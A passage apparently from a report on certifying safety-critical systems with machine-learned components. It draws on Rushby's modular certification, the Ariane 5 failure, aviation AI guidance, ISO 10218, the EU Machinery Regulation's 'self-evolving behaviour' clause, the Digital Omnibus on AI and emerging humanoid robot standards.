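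Rushby's example is Concorde's tyres. In normal operation, a tyre affects the aircraft through the wheel and through the heat it gives off after the crew retracts the undercarriage. An engineer can turn these effects into requirements on strength and durability. But pieces of a disintegrating tyre can also penetrate the fuel tanks in the wing. This hazard might not exist on another aircraft, and an engineer can't tell whether it does by examining the tyre alone. He concludes that modular certification in its most general form is infeasible.

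Older airliners had a separate computer for each function, such as the autopilot, so a fault in one had few ways to reach another. Newer designs run many functions on shared computers. Rushby then narrows the aim to two programs meant for a given aircraft, such as the engine controller and the thrust reverser's controller. He finds three conditions for certifying each program using only assumptions about the other.

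**Partitioning.** A failed program must not be able to overwrite another program's memory, use up its computing time or block its messages. Something outside the programs has to enforce this, because a failed program may no longer behave as specified. In the designs that Rushby discusses, the data bus that connects the computers does this.

In assume-guarantee reasoning, as in contract-based design, engineers prove how each program behaves by making assumptions about the other. They need a sound rule for combining the two proofs so that the argument isn't circular.

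**Separation of normal and abnormal properties.** Ordinary contracts describe how components behave when they are working. For certification, the thrust reverser's engineers also need to know what the engine controller guarantees after it has partly failed. Ideally, a function stays safe whatever the components around it do, and performs better when they work correctly.

With these in place, engineers have to show that each program performs its function safely under all the faults it is supposed to tolerate, and that it delivers one of its normal or abnormal guarantees. They also have to rule out a domino effect. Rushby does this by ranking guarantees and internal faults in levels, with 0 as normal. If a program's own faults are at level *i* and all its neighbours deliver guarantees at level *i* or better, the program must do so too. A moderate failure can then spread without getting worse.

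Rushby advises against making a program wait for its neighbour to confirm that a message has arrived, even though waiting seems safer. If the neighbour has failed, the confirmation never comes and the working program waits forever.

Partitioning suits learned components well. If the picking robot's detector and its stop logic share a computer, a partition can prevent a malfunctioning detector from taking the computing resources the stop logic needs, and engineers can build the partition without understanding the detector. Abnormal guarantees are harder to provide. A conventional sensor can often detect and report its own failure, but a detector that misses a kneeling worker sends the same message as when the aisle is empty. The only safe approach may be to assume nothing about the detector, which is how the independent guards in a Simplex design treat the AI.

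Rushby's scheme is also more limited than its name suggests. It certifies each program for its function in a particular aircraft, so a manufacturer that moves the program to another aircraft has to show again that the program controls the new aircraft safely.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up less than a minute after its engine started. The fault was in non-AI software for the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's position and movement. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

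One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity from a 64-bit format into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value never came close to that limit. Engineers had analysed seven such conversions and protected four of them against overflow. They left the other three unprotected to save computing time, because they believed that physical limits or a wide margin made an overflow impossible. Ariane 5 followed a different trajectory and built up horizontal velocity about five times as fast, so the number exceeded the limit around 30 seconds after lift-off.

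The failure then spread in steps:

1. The backup unit stopped. Its specification required the processor to shut down after any such error, on the theory that errors came from random hardware faults and the other unit would still be working.
2. The active unit ran identical software on the same flight, so it stopped for the same reason within a tenth of a second.
3. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read them as flight data.
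4. The main computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned too sharply, began to break up and destroyed itself.

The routine aligned the system before launch and served no purpose after lift-off on Ariane 5. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. ZVEI describes the same issue with purchased software, which often contains functions that a particular buyer doesn't need. ISO 26262 accepts such code if the buyer can ensure that it stays inactive, but ZVEI says aviation projects have to remove it.

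Rushby's conditions help identify what failed. Partitioning would not have saved the rocket, because the inertial unit did not corrupt the main computer's memory but sent it bad data, which partitioning can't prevent. The assumption about horizontal velocity was false. The unit's designers accepted its abnormal behaviour, which was to stop and send diagnostics, but the main computer could not handle it safely. A small error in a routine that was no longer needed led to the loss of all guidance, a clear example of the domino effect.

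More flights on Ariane 4 would have added to the unit's good record without testing Ariane 5's trajectory. Including that trajectory in the unit's requirements and testing the real unit against it would have helped, and would have taken less effort. However, the project had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the requirements, and the system tests used a simulation of the unit. When investigators later ran the actual software with the actual trajectory, they reproduced the failure.

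### Aviation's AI rules in late 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the furthest along. In November 2025 it published its first proposal for AI rules, in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets general requirements on assurance, human factors and ethics for AI that assists people or cooperates with them. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026 and the agency had not published its responses by September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but the agency had not done so by September. The framework is therefore still a draft, and manufacturers have no final rules under which they could get a learned component approved.

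EASA works on both levels. Its guidance has separate steps for verifying the trained model, the version installed on the aircraft's hardware and the "requirements allocated to the AI/ML constituent". In a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a clear link between this evidence and the aviation safety assessment, and concedes that engineers may struggle to describe a learned component's behaviour fully by assigning requirements to it. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, which matters for the No Entry alert because its mild requirements depend on an attentive pilot.

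In June, EASA (2026) published for comment a draft that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and to advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. The draft goes beyond what the proposed rules cover.

The industry standard that engineers would use in practice is also unfinished. SAE International and the European body EUROCAE are writing it under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. In August 2025, their target date was June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting material, including an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, is due in mid-2027. The standard covers systems and equipment that use machine learning, so it applies mainly to components, whose requirements come from the aircraft.

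The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap is a plan and does not create an approval route. The FAA wants to begin with low-risk uses, rely on industry standards where it can, and distinguish AI that has finished learning from AI that keeps learning in service. The roadmap covers methods for assuring AI functions and keeps the principle that the FAA approves the aircraft. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a final report from June 2026 on research that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

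None of these documents would let a supplier sell a learned component as approved for any aircraft. Even with a finished standard, the supplier would still need a hazard assessment that only the aircraft's designers can provide, so the lack of a finished standard is probably not the main obstacle.

### What certification practice lacks for machine learning

Training examples take the place of a written specification for a learned component. In their 2025 report, the National Academies therefore want developers to specify how much data each scenario needs and how the data must vary, but they find that the tools for this don't exist yet. They also want the team that checks the component to draw up data requirements independently, because it might think of cases the developers missed, such as kneeling workers.

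A model can also score well on a test for the wrong reason. The report mentions a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A person detector could similarly learn to recognise the orange vests in its training pictures, pass every test in which people wear them, and miss a visitor in a grey coat. The National Academies find that checking for such shortcuts requires better test data and better ways to explain a model's answers.

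Components should also report calibrated estimates of their uncertainty. When a detector reports 99 percent confidence, it should be right 99 percent of the time. Calibration is useful, but the system also has to act on the uncertainty, for example by slowing down and scanning again. If a robot drives at full speed whenever a calibrated detector reports 99 percent confidence that the aisle is empty, somebody will be in the aisle in one of every hundred such cases.

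An approval applies only inside the machine's operating domain, so the machine has to detect when it has left, which may require learned perception. Developers train and test that perception on examples of unfamiliar conditions and assume that future surprises will resemble those examples. The National Academies state that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

They conclude that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because training favours common cases over rare ones, and that developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operating domain. This goal is sensible but hard to reconcile with the report's view that learned perception will never be perfect and that the system's design has to allow for this. It also fits poorly with how authorities work, because an approval applies to one fixed version. According to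 the report, machines in open surroundings will keep meeting new things, so their makers should collect data and retrain them. A manufacturer who retrains a detector every month would need an authority that can assess a new version every month.

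## Approving robots and machinery

Unlike aircraft, most factory and warehouse robots are sold without any authority approving them. In the European Union (EU), the manufacturer usually assesses the machine and signs a declaration that the machine meets the law. International standards divide the engineering work between the firm that makes a robot and the firm that puts it to use. EU law requires an outside assessor for a few kinds of product, including some learned components.

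### The robot and the cell

In February 2025, ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, had its first major revision since 2011. Part 1 is for the manufacturer and treats the robot as partly completed machinery, meaning it can't yet perform a specific task. A newly delivered arm has no gripper, program or load, so nobody can say how dangerous it will be. Part 2 covers the finished installation from design to disposal (ISO, 2025) and makes the integrator responsible for it.

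Nelson Shea (2025) distinguishes a robot application from a robot cell in *Warning! Explicit Content*. She works for the robot maker Universal Robots and has chaired the ISO group responsible for the standard. An application includes the tool on the arm, the task program, the objects the robot handles and the intended use. It becomes a cell once the integrator has added safeguards. These can be scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions instead of a fence.

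The 2011 edition required only a few safety functions in the robot, while the new one requires more than 20. Manufacturers also have to explain how the robot's speed limit applies when its base moves, for example along a rail. The picking robot's base also moves. If its arm is limited to 1 m/s relative to the base and the base drives at 1.5 m/s, the gripper can move at 2.5 m/s relative to the floor.

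For the picking robot, the duties might divide like this:

| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Arm's manufacturer | Build in the required safety functions; state the arm's limits and how to assemble it safely |
| Base's manufacturer | Provide safe driving and braking; state the braking distance for each load |
| Suppliers of the scanner and the detector | State what each device detects, how fast and under which conditions |
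| Integrator | Assess the arm, base, gripper, boxes, programs and aisle together; set the scanner's zone; test the stop; write the user manual |
| Operator | Keep to the intended use; train staff; check with the integrator before changing loads or schedules |

A warehouse company that buys the parts and assembles them itself takes on the integrator's duties. Nelson Shea warns that many such companies don't realise Part 2 applies to them.

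Part 2 also doesn't cover places open to the public, or loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as acids and bases. An integrator could therefore follow it completely without considering what happens when the robot packs bleach next to ammonia.

### Why "collaborative robot" disappeared

Manufacturers used to sell some robot arms as collaborative robots, or cobots, which suggested that anyone could work beside them safely. Manufacturing Dive reports that the revised standard and its American counterpart now use the term "collaborative application" instead of applying the label to a machine.

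A force limit that protects a person from a robot arm holding a sponge may not protect them from the same arm holding a blade. Suppose the arm stops when it presses on something with more than 100 newtons, about the weight of 10 kilograms. If the sponge touches the person over 20 square centimetres, the pressure is at most 5 newtons per square centimetre. If the blade's edge touches them over 0.01 square centimetres, the pressure can reach 10,000 newtons per square centimetre, 2,000 times as high.

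John Jakomin of Slip Robotics told Manufacturing Dive that collaboration is "a feature of how the robot is utilized" and not a property of the robot. The integrator therefore has to assess each application and reassess it if the tool changes. The standard includes four ways to protect people: limiting power and force, monitoring speed and distance, using a monitored stop, and letting a person guide the arm by hand. The picking robot relies on speed and distance monitoring and the monitored stop, because a force limit does little to protect people from a heavy box that falls.

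### An arm on wheels

The picking robot falls under more than one standard. ISO 10218-2 excludes driving hazards when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform or a driverless truck. ISO 3691-4, the international standard for driverless industrial trucks, covers the driving. In the United States, R15.08 covers industrial mobile robots, including those that carry an arm.

An integrator who applied one standard to the arm and another to the base could still miss hazards of the combination. The picking robot needs 3.59 metres to stop in time, and its detector picks up people within 4 metres. If the arm sticks out 0.8 metres in front while the robot drives, the distance needed grows to 4.39 metres, beyond the detector's range. The robot can avoid this by folding its arm before it drives off, but that requirement only emerges when the arm and base are assessed together.

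### What the Machinery Regulation requires

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a directive from 2006. It divides duties in a similar way to ISO 10218. The manufacturer of partly completed machinery supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which covers only the requirements that apply before assembly. Whoever completes the machine draws up a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE marking and takes legal responsibility. A company that builds a machine for its own use counts as its manufacturer.

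For some products, the manufacturer must also involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Annex I lists these products in two parts.

| Product | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Machinery not listed in Annex I | Manufacturer |
| Part B, including devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions | Manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements; otherwise a notified body |
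| Part A, point 5: safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning | Notified body |
| Part A, point 6: machinery with such systems built in | Notified body for those systems, manufacturer for the rest |

A manufacturer that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to have met the requirements the standard covers. The laser scanner belongs in Part B. A learned person detector may belong in Part A, where the manufacturer needs a notified body even if it follows a standard.

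Point 5 covers a detector that its supplier sells separately, even if it is only software. Point 6 covers a detector that the robot's manufacturer develops and builds in. Point 6 applies "in respect only of those systems", so the notified body assesses the learned safety system and not the complete robot. The assessor will need information about the scanner and the brakes, because the detector's permitted miss rate depends on them. But the manufacturer is responsible for assessing the planner, the arm's model, the brakes and how everything works together.

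In the recitals, which explain a law's purpose, the European Union says that a machine doesn't need a new third-party assessment just because it contains a safety component that has already passed one. An integrator who buys an assessed detector may therefore never need a third party to assess whether it suits the robot. In another recital, the European Union acknowledges that the safety of the whole machine depends on how its components interact, and asks manufacturers to assess all of these interactions.

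EU law requires independent assessment of a learned safety component but lets the manufacturer assess the whole system, which is the weakest part of the arrangement. Aviation authorities, by contrast, approve the whole aircraft. The robot that crushed an operator against a steel pole in 1984 contained no learned component, so the EU rules would not have required an outside body to check the gap between the robot and the pole.

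### Which components have a safety function

The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A detector that slows the robot near people seems to fit that definition, even if a manufacturer tries to avoid the notified body by declaring that the detector only helps the robot plan its route and that the scanner provides the safety.

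The safety case must match the declaration. The warehouse calculation allows 5 × 10⁻⁷ strikes per encounter and relies on both the detector and the scanner. If the detector is left out, the scanner stop must meet that limit alone, and its failure rate of one in 1,000 demands is 2,000 times too high. A manufacturer who uses the detector's miss rate to reach the safety goal has therefore given the detector a safety function, even if the product brochure describes it as something else.

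Point 6 doesn't cover the arm's model or the planner because neither has a protective purpose, although a mistake by either could hurt someone. Excluding them is reasonable if an independent stop can prevent the injury. But for the bleach and ammonia, the planner's judgement may be the only protection, and a manufacturer who relies on it that way has arguably made it a safety system.

The regulation also covers changes made after delivery. Manufacturers must ensure that each uploaded version of the safety software can be traced for five years after its upload. Their original risk assessment must cover any updates they plan. Anyone else who makes a "substantial modification" takes on the manufacturer's duties, but the definition is narrow. The change must create a hazard or increase a risk, and must also require either new protective devices that involve altering the safety control system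 or new measures for stability or strength. If an operator retrains the arm's model and the arm starts swinging boxes closer to people, the change may not count as long as the existing stop still provides enough protection.

### Does a frozen model evolve?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". Most learned components stop learning before delivery, so Part A could cover most learned safety systems or very few, depending on what the phrase means.

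Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells assessments of AI, argues that a frozen model counts because the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, and it matters little whether training continues. On this reading, nearly every machine-learned person detector with a safety function would need assessment by a notified body.

The narrower reading is that only systems that can still change in use are self-evolving. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Control systems in the new regulation* supports this reading. It identifies the products concerned by a combination of two separate properties, machine learning and self-evolving behaviour, and the second would be redundant if every trained model had it.

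The recitals support both sides. One excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it, in the ordinary sense, to recognise people. Another recital justifies outside assessment on the grounds that the systems depend on data and are opaque, autonomous and connected. A frozen detector also depends on data and is opaque.

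Although the narrower reading fits the wording better, Intertek's fits the purpose and makes more engineering sense. A detector that misses kneeling workers because it was trained on too few pictures of them is just as dangerous whether or not it keeps learning.

The European Commission could clarify the matter in its guide to the regulation, but has not yet done so. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, from a company that makes software for CE marking, reports that the first four chapters of the Commission's guide, on subjects such as cybersecurity and vibration, came out in provisional form in November 2026. The editorial group had not fully agreed on the draft about AI in safety functions. The Commission's guide won't be legally binding.

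Four European associations of machine makers have asked for points 5 and 6 to apply later, according to IBF Solutions. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Machinery Regulation in July 2026, did not postpone them. With a few weeks left before they apply, a manufacturer of a frozen detector can pay for an assessment that may prove unnecessary, or rely on the narrower reading and risk having to withdraw the product. It could also give the whole safety function to a conventional scanner, if the scanner is good enough.

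### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. An AI system in a product can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. A learned detector in a robot would therefore have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changes this. The European Parliament adopted its position by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*.

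The Omnibus first narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of assistance, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control doesn't qualify. But under the next paragraph, any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety does qualify, which removes much of the exemption. A program that chooses the fastest picking order falls outside the definition. The arm's model has no safety purpose either, but it could still qualify because its failure might injure someone.

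The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a safety component, which requires the component to be designed or intended for a safety function. The same model could therefore be a safety component under one law but not the other.

The Omnibus also moves machinery to a different list in the AI Act, so that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as training data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management and reporting serious incidents. It must do this through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Until harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers may use those developed for the AI Act.

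| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 24 July 2026 | Publication of the Omnibus, in force three days later |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation applies |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act requirements apply to stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act requirements apply to high-risk AI in other regulated products; deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |

KAN is the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the machinery amendment came at short notice and stayed contentious for a long time.

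Trade unions object to the change. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) imagine a forklift whose AI braking fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. They argue that the change leaves manufacturers without AI-specific duties for up to two years, that nobody knows how completely the Commission will transfer the safeguards, and that standards can't create protections missing from the law. They also fear that a still narrower definition could exclude systems like AI-supported braking.

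The defence is that applying two laws to one machine duplicates work without making anyone safer. VDMA, the association of German machine builders, argues in Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that EU law already regulates machine safety strictly, including the use of AI. But VDMA also criticised the negotiations, warning that additions were complicating the solution. It preferred to keep the original rules if lawmakers couldn't agree on a real simplification. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, concludes that the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on the delegated act.

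Two facts weaken the unions' point about the two-year gap. The AI Act's requirements for AI built into products did not yet apply in July 2026, and the Omnibus delayed them to August 2028 for other products too. The Machinery Regulation, which requires outside assessment of self-evolving safety systems, will also apply in the meantime. It requires machines with such systems to be able to record data on their safety software's decisions and to keep the data for a year. But the data serve only to show conformity to a national authority that asks for them, so the forklift driver and the safety representative still have no right to see them.

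Their concern about the content is stronger. The new requirements will cover only AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, and that classification depends on whether the product needs third-party assessment. If frozen models don't count as self-evolving, a frozen detector could avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new requirements. The Commission's rules on training data, however good, might then not apply to most of the detectors in use.

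### Standards for AI in safety functions

A notified body also needs technical criteria, which are still being developed. According to IBF Solutions, the draft of the new EN ISO 12100, the basic standard on machinery risk assessment, covers unintended self-developing behaviour of AI. The 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 addresses AI in safety functions more directly.

TR 5469 sorts AI in two ways, one of which is by how well engineers can justify it. Class I covers AI that engineers can develop and review under existing safety standards. Class II covers AI for which those standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that provide the necessary properties. Class III covers AI for which no such methods are known. The person detector might reach Class II if its task is narrow and its data are good. The language model that plans the robot's work is probably in Class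 III.

The other way to classify AI is by its use. The highest usage level covers AI that makes decisions inside a safety function, such as a detector that triggers the stop. A lower level covers AI outside the safety function that can affect it indirectly. The arm's model belongs there, because its mistakes affect how often the stop has to act. The lowest level covers AI that can't influence the safety function because engineers have separated the two.

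Together, the two scales support the rule that the less engineers can justify a model, the further they should keep it from the safety function. For example, a language model may be acceptable for ordering boxes but not for deciding when to brake.

A technical report only gives information, so a manufacturer can't conform to it. ISO and IEC intended its successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, to set requirements and to include guidance and worked examples. That should give assessors more definite criteria to check against.

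### Humanoids

Humanoid robots are harder to approve because one that balances on two legs may have no safe state when its power fails. ISO is preparing a standard for them, ISO 25785-1, which was a committee draft in June 2026. A committee draft is an early version for national experts to comment on, and further rounds of comment and voting normally follow before publication.

The scope covers industrial mobile robots that balance actively on legs or wheels, not only humanoids. It is limited to industrial use, so it won't establish what is safe in a kitchen or a care home. Part 1 concerns the robot itself, so somebody will still have to assess the robot together with its task, its load and the people around it.

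A study group of the engineering association IEEE concluded in 2025 that humanoids need standards for how to classify them, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. Measuring stability is the most urgent of these for physical safety. Testing whether a stationary machine tips over on a slope doesn't show whether a walking robot can recover from a push. China set out a plan for humanoid standards in August 2026, but manufacturers can't use the plan itself to test their robots.

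The Machinery Regulation will apply to industrial humanoids even without a dedicated standard, and several of its general requirements are difficult for them to meet. A machine must be stable enough not to fall during any action. Losing power must not create a hazard. An emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, which rules out simply cutting a humanoid's power.

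The regulation allows other solutions. An emergency stop may first trigger protective movements, such as a robot sitting down. A machine may also keep its motors powered while stopped if something monitors that it stays stopped. If an objective cannot be met with the state of the art, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. A manufacturer could hardly use that clause to excuse a robot's fall onto a bystander if a practical alternative would have prevented it.

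### What a manufacturer can claim meanwhile

A manufacturer can legally sell a humanoid or a mobile picking robot in the EU before a dedicated standard exists, because harmonised standards are voluntary. The manufacturer must still assess the risks, show in the technical documentation how the robot meets each relevant requirement, and declare conformity for a stated use. Without a harmonised standard, there is no presumption of conformity, so the manufacturer must justify its own solutions. If a learned system performs a safety function, the manufacturer may also need a notified body.

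If the robot can't yet perform a specific application, the manufacturer can instead sell it as partly completed machinery. The declaration of incorporation then covers only part of the work, and the integrator has to complete the machine before anyone uses it. This classification may suit an arm without a gripper, but it is less convincing for a humanoid that arrives ready to carry boxes.

Claims about components are also legitimate if they are specific. A manufacturer can state that the stop function reaches performance level d, or that a notified body has assessed version 3.2 of the person detector for given conditions. Neither statement justifies claiming that the robot is safe around people. A manufacturer can't claim certification to a published ISO safety standard for humanoids, because ISO 25785-1 is still a draft. A robot that matches the current draft may not match the final text.

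Buyers can check on the machine itself whether a notified body took part in the assessment, because the body's identification number then follows the CE marking. A humanoid with a CE marking and no number may be lawful, but only the organisation selling it has been required to judge it safe.
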